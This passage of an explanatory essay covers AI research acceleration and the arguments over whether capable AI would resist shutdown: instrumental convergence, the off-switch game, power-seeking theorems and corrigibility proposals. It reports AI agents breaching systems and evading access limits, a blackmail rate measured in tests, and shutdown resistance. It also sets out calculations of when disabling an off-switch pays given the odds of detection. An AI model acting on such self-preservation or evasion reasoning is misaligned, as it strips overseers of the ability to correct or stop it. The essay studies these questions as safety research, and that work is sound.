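To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at that time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. (The staff were describing Mythos Preview and not Opus 4.8, so the two numbers don't match perfectly.)

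The result is only as good as the survey. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would put the feedback much further below the threshold:

| Total gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point |
| --- | --- |
| 1.4-fold | 2% |
| Twofold | 4% |
| Fourfold | 9% |
| 9.4-fold | 15% |

Even the figures in this table may overstate how much AI speeds up research, because they describe the increase in people's output, and human labour is only one part of research.

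However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gains have probably been growing. If the first ten points had made researchers only 1.5 times as productive, and the last six had raised that to four times, each of the last six would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising for this reason, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

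The threshold is uncertain too. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the main training stage. A newer estimate puts the improvement from all stages together at tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the reported fourfold gain would be enough to pass it. But research effort has probably grown faster as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

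Another of their formulas gives a partial check that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. They estimate, from older data, that one extra point of ability is worth as much as running between 16% and 35% more AI workers. How much this adds to research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI workers. At 35%, that share would have to reach about half before the loop could sustain itself, but at 16%, even the entire budget would fall just short. The companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

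Judging by these numbers, the loop was probably not sustaining itself by the middle of 2026. But it may not be far from doing so, since revising one estimate could move the threshold below the current figure.

### Has AI progress actually become faster?

Researchers can become several times as productive without making AI progress several times as fast, because the computing power for their experiments has not grown in proportion. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed.

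Redwood's post disputes the size of that gap. Ten times the reported gain would mean that people worked about 40 times as fast, which the post's author thinks would much more than double the pace. He guesses that a fivefold speed-up of human work would be enough to double it, and he reads the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as requiring a speed-up of about eightfold.

These numbers can be used to estimate how much faster AI progress is now. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of the speed at which staff work, and Anthropic's staff really work four times as fast, then progress is about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's assumption, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's, and 1.8 times on Redwood's. If the staff are only twice as fast, the range is 1.1 to 1.35. An acceleration of this size could be hard to notice in benchmark scores, which also reflect how much companies spend.

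Todd reaches a similar conclusion from the public data. AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. He thinks some apparent signs of acceleration have other explanations, such as an unusually large increase in the computing power used for a single model. In September, Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) was more doubtful, reading the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks unaided show a clear rise between March and October, though OpenAI made the estimates itself, using its own tasks.

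The Interconnects newsletter article *State of play of AI progress* calls the scenario in *AI 2027* "very unlikely". In that scenario, AI doubles the speed of research and eventually makes it 100 times as fast, all within a few years. The article instead predicts that AI will become more reliable in areas where it already works, without the sudden leap that game-playing programs made. A reader could accept that criticism and still expect a tenfold acceleration.

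### What researchers expect

Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 took seriously the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but doubted that growth would be explosive. Only two clearly rejected recursive improvement, while researchers in 16 of the 25 interviews were sceptical of explosive growth for technical reasons. They mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

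People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while several academics thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Academics had seen decades of broken promises, and one PhD student said people who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have reasons to be biased, since the companies need to impress investors and tend to hire believers, while universities reward criticism.

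Forecasts have moved earlier since then, but they are not all about the same event:

- Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a chance of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.
- OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, and the company has an interest in sounding confident about it.
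- The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at an AI company. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date forward from late 2029.
- Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and get research projects of several months by mid-2028. Their trend has the length doubling about every three months, slightly faster than the 3.6 months that METR's November update implies.

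None of these is a forecast of an intelligence explosion, because an AI could train its successor without human help and still take as long as people do. The closest to a forecast of speed is an August 2025 study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. In it, METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those answers predate most of the evidence from 2026, so both groups might give higher numbers now.

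### Pauses and other political brakes

People can also stop the loop on purpose, which Chalmers listed among the things that might prevent a singularity. Scientific American reported that Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, to give safety research and social institutions time to catch up.

The pauses that followed were shorter and came after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a much broader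 pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the interruption did not keep new models off the market for long. The pauses show that a company will stop a profitable training run when its own systems frighten it, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop for months while a competitor continued.

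Public opposition could slow the loop indirectly by limiting the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations matter most if experiments are the bottleneck, and much less if software can improve quickly on the chips that companies already own.

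Competition is the main reason to doubt that a long pause would happen. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks one company stopping alone would only change who was in the lead. It therefore proposes that several leading developers, in more than one country, should be able to stop together and verify that the others have stopped.

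## Why would a superior AI protect itself from humans?

A superior AI would protect itself from humans if staying on helped it pursue its goals and the benefits of resisting shutdown outweighed the drawbacks. It would not need to fear death or hate people, and the same reasoning applies to simple agents. But the reason to resist can be weak, and other goals can matter more. An AI might also resist for a different reason, such as imitating characters in the stories it learned from.

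### Four possible causes

Self-preservation means behaviour that keeps a system running or stops people from replacing it, whatever the cause. At least four things could cause it in an AI:

- Survival could be a means to other goals. An agent can't finish a task while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence.
- A language model could imitate human writing, which is full of people who want to live and robots that turn on their makers.
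- Training could encourage it by accident. Developers often reward a model for finishing tasks, and the model may learn to get round anything in the way, including an order to shut down.
- People could build it in, as Asimov's robot manufacturer did with the Third Law, or select for it without meaning to. If companies keep and copy the systems that are hardest to remove, such systems will become more common.

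These causes would lead to different behaviour. An agent that resists to finish a task should stop resisting once the task is done. A model that imitates stories might resist most when its situation resembles a story, even if it has nothing to gain. A model that has learned to get round obstacles might treat a shutdown command like any other obstacle.

Different explanations for the resistance also call for different remedies. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) explains the resistance seen in tests mainly as a means to other goals. It also reports a suggestion from Palisade Research, which ran some of those tests, that rewards for correct answers in mathematics and coding are partly responsible. Anthropic cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19% by training Claude on AI safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Stories about AI may therefore have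 helped to cause the behaviour, although the training could have worked in some other way.

The claim that a superior AI would defend itself usually rests on the idea that survival is a means to other goals, because only that idea would apply to almost any capable agent, no matter how people built it.

### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. Even if nobody had programmed it to do so, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

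Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the core of the argument. A robot that wants to play good chess can't play when it is switched off, so it should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and thought they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He argued that, besides protecting itself, an AI would try to improve itself, act rationally, keep its goals unchanged, avoid fooling itself about its success, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

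*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would help with so wide a range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Survival is one of Bostrom's examples. An agent whose final goal extends into the future will often be able to make success more likely if it still exists then, so it has a reason now to try to keep existing. Bostrom concludes only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions, which is a more careful claim than many people make when they repeat the argument.

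He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Most people file their tax returns, and doing so helps them with almost anything else they want, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

### Wouldn't a superior AI have better goals?

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a truly intelligent machine might still consider making paperclips worth fighting for. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and an agent could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach.

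The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a superintelligence would, by definition, also be better than people at ethical reasoning, and so would revise a silly goal. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI needs some standard for comparing two goals. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which will usually be the one it already has. If it switched to protecting ecosystems because they mattered more, then making paperclips was never its only final goal.

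This reply is convincing for an agent that has exactly one final goal and knows what it is. It may not apply to people, who are often unsure what they ultimately want, or to an AI that learned its goals from people. Häggström also leaves open some questions about moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't tell us which goals would be easy to give an AI. If an AI can lack any particular final goal, it can lack the wish to live, so anyone who expects it to resist shutdown has to explain why it would, instead of assuming that it wants to survive.

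### Protecting the goal

Goal preservation means behaviour that stops people from changing a system's goals. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom considers goal preservation even more fundamental than survival for software agents. A program can copy itself exactly, so it might lose little if people deleted one copy. But if they retrained every copy to pursue a different goal, none would be left to pursue the original one. An AI could therefore accept shutdown and still resist retraining.

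An agent sometimes has reason to change its own goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip-making AI unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip-making AI agrees because giving up its goal leads to more paperclips.

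Southan, Ward and Semler raise a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational. It is less clear that the argument changes what a paperclip-maximiser would do, since the agent still wants paperclips when it decides whether to let its goal be changed.

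### The robot that fetches coffee

The most famous form of the argument is computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 public exchange in which he defended a mathematical version. Russell described a Markov decision process, a simplified world in which an agent picks the actions that bring it the most reward on average. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

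Suppose the human would switch the robot off with probability *ε*, and nothing else can go wrong. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − *ε* if it leaves the button alone and with probability 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever *ε* is above zero. Russell stressed that the robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" and no survival instinct to make this choice.

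A robot doesn't need consciousness to protect itself, because comparing the outcomes of staying on and being switched off gives the same result whether or not the robot feels anything. It doesn't need superhuman intelligence either, because a very simple program can tell which of two numbers is larger. Greater intelligence would, however, make it more likely to notice that it has an off-switch and to think of ways around it.

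The neuroscientist Tony Zador replied that a real robot that killed people would run a considerable risk of retaliation. Russell answered that he had only said what was optimal in the world he had defined. Both were right, because pressing the button carries no penalty in Russell's world but would risk retaliation in reality.

### When does resistance pay?

Suppose an agent succeeds at its task 70% of the time if it leaves its off-switch alone, and 95% of the time if it disables the switch. An agent that chooses whatever makes success most likely will disable the switch. Now suppose people discover the tampering half the time, and cancel the task when they do. Disabling the switch then gives a success rate of 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, so the same agent will leave it alone.

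If *d* is the chance of discovery, disabling the switch pays only when:

(1 − d) × 0.95 > 0.70

In this example, tampering benefits the agent only if *d*, the chance that people catch it, is below about 26%. The original figures also imply a 26% chance that people would use the switch, if its only effect is to interrupt the task at random. So people must be less likely to catch the agent than they were to switch it off.

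The length of the task matters too. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that people will switch the agent off, and that it otherwise always succeeds. If it disables the switch at the start, people again discover this half the time and cancel the task:

| Length of task | Success if it leaves the switch alone | Success if it disables the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 99% | 50% |
| 30 days | 74% | 50% |
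| 69 days | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 3% | 50% |

This agent has no reason to tamper during a short task, but a strong reason during a long one. A robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee doesn't need to survive after delivering it, but a robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee has a goal that never ends.

The calculation also assumes that people interrupt work that would have succeeded. If they stopped the agent only when it was about to fail, it would succeed just as often with a working switch and would gain nothing by disabling the switch. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes this condition explicit by limiting the argument to agents that see no value in human correction.

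The agent in the example is also indifferent to what people want. If it instead counted defying its operators as a loss worth *w* times the value of the task, disabling the switch with no risk of discovery would be worth 0.95 − *w*, compared with 0.70 for leaving it alone. The agent would then leave the switch alone if *w* were more than 0.25.

Clark notes that, instead of disabling the switch, an agent might comply, make itself indispensable, or influence the people who could override it. Its choice depends on the relative drawbacks of these options. If the drawbacks of each outweigh its benefits, the agent has a reason to prefer a world without the switch but no reason to act on that preference.

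### Do survival instincts come only from evolution?

Animals want to survive because evolution favoured those that did, and nobody has to give a machine the same instinct. LeCun and Zador made this argument in Scientific American in 2019, writing that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument.

Bostrom agrees with the premise because it is close to his own orthogonality thesis. The evolutionary argument shows that an AI need not value survival for its own sake, but Russell's robot doesn't value it that way either. To answer Russell, LeCun needed a reason to think that an AI would not value survival as a means to another goal.

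One of his arguments in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* was that instrumental goals influence behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he argued, orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, would try to dominate each other. This is some evidence that intelligent creatures need not seek power, but it doesn't extend to self-preservation, because orangutans certainly try to stay alive.

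LeCun's main reply was that only very stupid people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. He thought designers could avoid the problem with simple terms in the objective, the mathematical statement of what the machine tries to achieve. They would also include a way to add terms if the machine behaved badly.

Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks, and Russell took this as proof that it had been using the wrong objective. But the example also supports LeCun, because the company noticed the problem and changed the system without resistance. Nobody knows whether that would still work with an AI that understood the change and had a reason to prevent it. An AI that tried to preserve its goals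 could block LeCun's plan to add terms to its objective later.

Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the goals right, while Russell would not. LeCun's plan has become harder to apply to today's language models, because developers shape their behaviour through training and can't simply read their goals or add a line to them.

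### What would an AI with random desires do?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. He gives every possible outcome a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent of each other and have the same average for every outcome. He then works out what a rational Sia would choose.

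Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions with different expected consequences, so if she can only stay on or shut down, the odds are even. With more options the odds can be uneven, but Gallow finds no general tendency to choose survival, better thinking, new technology or more resources.

He does find three weaker tendencies. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that give her more choices later, and, in many decisions, that preserve her desires.

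A simple case shows why Sia would tend to preserve her desires. She can keep them and then choose between outcomes A and B, or accept new desires that will certainly make her choose A. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of the two outcomes she prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, A with different desires. When the values she assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, the third is the highest only a third of the time, so she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

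The same reasoning seems to favour survival. If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets Sia choose among ten, her favourite outcome will be one of those ten about 91% of the time. Gallow warns that having more choices is not the same as surviving. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which may kill her but lets her choose again if she lives. If her desires are random, she will probably play.

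The example is clever but unusual, since switching an agent off normally ends its choices. In an online reply to a critic, Gallow added that actions that open up more choices also tend to leave more to chance, so two of the tendencies he describes can conflict. He said he had "no idea" which would be stronger in the critic's example.

Gallow also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. Similarly, disabling its off-switch could help an AI achieve its ends but not be worth attempting, because the AI might be caught.

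Clark answers that his argument doesn't depend on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down before it finishes makes success less likely, whatever the odds are for other goals. He concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

Gallow's result is a good objection to Russell's remark, in an earlier interview, that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, but a weaker objection to worries about the agents companies are building. Developers train these agents to complete tasks rather than picking their goals at random, and most tasks require the agent to be running. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it, but sets the point aside to test the thesis in its general form.

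### What if the AI has many goals?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds a gap in the argument even for agents that do maximise something. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but the agent will act on all of its goals together. It might also care about people's wishes or well-being, and those goals could count against resisting shutdown. To predict what it would do, we would need to know its goals and how much weight each has.

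The example with *w* shows that Thorstad is right, because two agents can want equally strongly to finish the same task, yet one will disable the switch while the other leaves it alone. He adds that to support fears of an existential catastrophe, the argument has to show that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause one. That is harder to show, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have.

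Clark argues that an AI devoted to human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity but might still have a reason to weaken people's power to override it. An AI that ran hospitals, for example, might expect to save more patients if nobody could switch it off, so its concern for their well-being would be a reason to resist. A goal of respecting people's wishes would be more useful for keeping control of the AI because it would be a reason not to resist, but developers would have to make that goal outweigh the concern for well-being.

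### Do AI systems have goals at all?

All these arguments describe an agent that consistently picks whatever best serves its goals, but real AI systems may not work like that. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) points out that a chess program searches only through chess moves. The program's goal has no meaning outside the game, so more computing power would never lead it to protect its power supply.

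This objection is correct for ordinary chess programs, and it is a fair criticism of Omohundro's example if his robot is just a chess program in a metal body. It is much less reassuring about an AI agent with command-line access, because the agent can choose any command the computer accepts, and one of those commands might disable the program that shuts it down.

Drexler has argued that even a very advanced AI need not be an agent that plans to achieve a goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes his view that a collection of specialised tools could take over more and more of AI research and become superhuman without containing any agent. Bostrom and others worried that people would build agents anyway, because agents can do more for them. That worry was justified, since companies now sell agents and compete to give them longer tasks.

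A language model connected to tools is still not clearly a goal-maximiser. It may work hard on a task in one conversation and drop it in the next because the user asked for something else. Thorstad doesn't pursue this doubt, but he cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who challenges representing AI systems as maximisers. The survival argument probably applies to a system to the extent that it keeps pursuing the same goal when circumstances change. Longer tasks are likely to strengthen that tendency, because an agent that forgets what it is doing can't finish them.

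Clark's version of the argument assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or finds them equally good. His argument doesn't cover an agent that does neither for some pairs of outcomes, and one leading proposal for making AI accept shutdown deliberately gives it such incomplete preferences.

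## Can it be proved that capable agents resist shutdown, and can one be built that does not?

Researchers have proved that certain idealised agents resist shutdown, but nobody has proved it for the AI systems that companies train. The proofs depend on assumptions about an agent's goals, and a trained system may not satisfy them. Researchers have also designed agents that have no reason to resist, and one such design has worked in simple computer games. But an agent that has no preference about whether it keeps running may fail to maintain its off-switch, or may achieve much less than it could by running longer.

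### Three endings against one

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and choose one of three other end states, where it then remains forever. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. There is therefore a three in four chance that the best one requires the agent to stay on.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this reasoning to a large class of Markov decision processes, the simplified worlds that Russell used for his coffee robot. It defines power as roughly the average reward an agent could get from a given position across many different goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it can get only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose among three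 end states has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three such rewards.

The theorem holds without assuming that rewards are random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to an ending other than shutdown. If a goal makes shutdown the best ending, swapping shutdown's reward with another ending's produces a goal that makes shutdown worth avoiding. "Most goals favour staying on" therefore means that, whatever goal you start with, most ways of rearranging its rewards favour staying on.

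Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops on one final screen forever, but a living player can reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's score, therefore make it best to avoid the ghost.

More power is not always better. In another of their examples, one route keeps more endings available but is a detour for most goals. With evenly spread rewards, it is the best route only a third of the time.

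### What the theorem leaves out

The shutdown result assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world and always acts optimally. It also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so rewards over any limited period don't matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely let an agent see everything and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They add that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

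The theorem also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose an arrangement at random. The paper includes this caveat too, but with a warning that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner has since become much more critical of the work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post presenting the theorem. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but thought it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI do what people intend. He also thought its picture of what rewards do was unrealistic.

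The theorem is about agents whose goal is to maximise reward. In training, however, the reward is a number that a program uses to adjust a neural network, making behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The finished network might try to maximise that number, but it might equally have learned habits or goals that merely led to high rewards during training. We can't tell from the theorem which of these happened.

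*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It considers a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn from experience. The argument relies on a decision-maker being "retargetable", meaning that changing some setting, such as its reward, would direct it towards a different outcome. This covers more realistic systems, but the argument still counts possible settings, and developers choose settings deliberately.

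In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the theorem to training. As Thorstad describes their model, training determines how an agent behaves in situations it has met, but every reward function that fits this behaviour is equally likely. If the agent then meets a new situation, with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, carrying on will earn more reward under most of the reward functions that fit its training, so it will probably resist shutdown.

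Thorstad replies with the example of an unattended albino snake. You have probably never come across one, but you know not to steal it, and you don't become more likely to steal it because there are many other bad things you could do with it. Modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. This objection seems right, because if training placed no limits on behaviour in new situations, a network that had learned addition from examples would be no more likely to get a new sum right than wrong. Thorstad accepts the more modest worry that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

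### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Russell's coffee robot treats the human as a random hazard. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what happens if the human has good reasons for using the switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan without permission, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

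Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the plan if it is bad.

The robot waits, which earns it 6 points more than its next best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, a robot in this game never gains by disabling the switch, and does strictly worse by disabling it if it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

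The benefit disappears if the robot is certain, and it shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e* in the example, which reaches zero when *e* is 3/7, or about 43%. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident in the same plan:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Benefit of waiting | Human error rate that cancels the benefit |
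| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% confident will bypass a human who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. If the human errs too often, the 60% robot instead switches itself off, because it expects its plan to do more harm than good.

A robot can be right to ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give its passenger an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

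The game assumes that the robot already wants to serve the human. A robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have no reason to care what the human's decision revealed about the human's interests. Even a well-meaning robot may become more confident as it learns, which would weaken its reason to wait for the human's decision. If that confidence were misplaced, people would especially need to be able to switch the robot off, but it would have little reason to let them.

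### An agent that cares only about outcomes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. In his setting, which Thorstad explains in detail, somebody may press a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely.

Suppose the agent expects an outcome worth 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down. The chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The expected value is then 7 for leaving the button alone, 9.4 for trying to prevent a press, and 4.6 for trying to cause one, so the agent tries to prevent it. If the values of running and shutting down were swapped, the agent would try to cause a press instead.

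Thornley's theorem doesn't require the agent to assign numbers to outcomes. It has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes it considers equally good.
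- It plans by predicting what it would choose later.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects while running to what it expects after a press. The last condition rules out an agent that simply dislikes tampering.

Thorstad replies that the theorem describes unconditional preferences, while safety depends on what the agent prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, or because the agent cares about doing what people ask.

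In the numerical example, suppose the request convinces the agent that continuing to run has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −100. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, less than the 4 the agent expects from shutdown. The agent now prefers to shut down, and it still satisfies all six of Thornley's conditions. If it also cares about obeying the request, it breaks the last condition, so the theorem no longer applies.

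Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what we want, or to train them specifically not to tamper with the shutdown button. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what we want, but points out that his dog is often disobedient and yet "will not eat me". He thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is still far from one that ignores an urgent warning and causes a catastrophe.

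This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem alone shows that advanced AI will resist shutdown. It is less reassuring as a safety plan, because people want an off-switch partly in case training has failed to make the agent care about their wishes. The reply works only if the agent has learned to care about those wishes, even if imperfectly.

### Designing an agent that accepts correction

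Corrigibility is the property of tolerating or assisting correction and shutdown by the responsible humans. Nate Soares and colleagues set out four requirements for it in 2015, which Thorstad lists. A corrigible agent should:

- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
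- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

Utility indifference is one way to attempt the first requirement. It adjusts an agent's goals so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not people shut it down. For example, an agent that expects a utility of 10 from running and 4 from shutdown would get a bonus of 6 for shutting down. It would then expect 10 either way, so it would gain nothing by preventing shutdown. The bonus has to be exact, because with 5 the agent would still prevent shutdown, and with 7 it would try to cause it.

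Even the right bonus doesn't make an agent corrigible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best Soares and his co-authors could do was make a robot indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off. Any small side benefit could then determine its choice, so the agent would disable the switch if doing so saved a little electricity. If the switch broke and repairs took effort, the agent would leave it broken, which fails the third requirement.

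The fourth requirement is difficult because an agent's indifference about its own shutdown button gives it no reason to put working buttons on agents it creates. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might create other agents to help with its task, perhaps by running copies of its own program on more machines. These helpers could keep working after people had shut down the original, and they might create helpers of their own.

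A recent and more speculative proposal, *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026), is to remove an AI's interest in its own survival. Mao aims for a system that values its existence only as far as it helps to achieve its goals. But Russell's coffee robot already meets that definition and still disables its off-switch, so Mao adds a constraint that would prevent the system from including its own existence in its plans. Training a model on 500 artificial examples made its writing sound more accepting of its own end on all five of the paper's measures. The paper did not test whether the model would accept shutdown, and a model can learn to sound calm about shutdown without becoming less likely to resist it.

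### No preference between a short life and a long one

Thornley's theorem applies only if the agent prefers running to shutdown or shutdown to running. His own proposal avoids this condition by building agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent, if it collects coins, would prefer three coins to two in a five-move game, but would have no preference between any five-move game and any two-move game.

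Having no preference between a longer and a shorter game is different from thinking them equally good. Suppose the agent thought a five-move game with two coins was as good as some two-move game. Since it prefers three coins to two in a five-move game, it would also have to prefer the five-move game with three coins to that two-move game. It would then have a reason to prolong the game. The design avoids this by making the agent's preferences incomplete, so that adding coins to the longer game never makes the agent prefer it to the shorter one.

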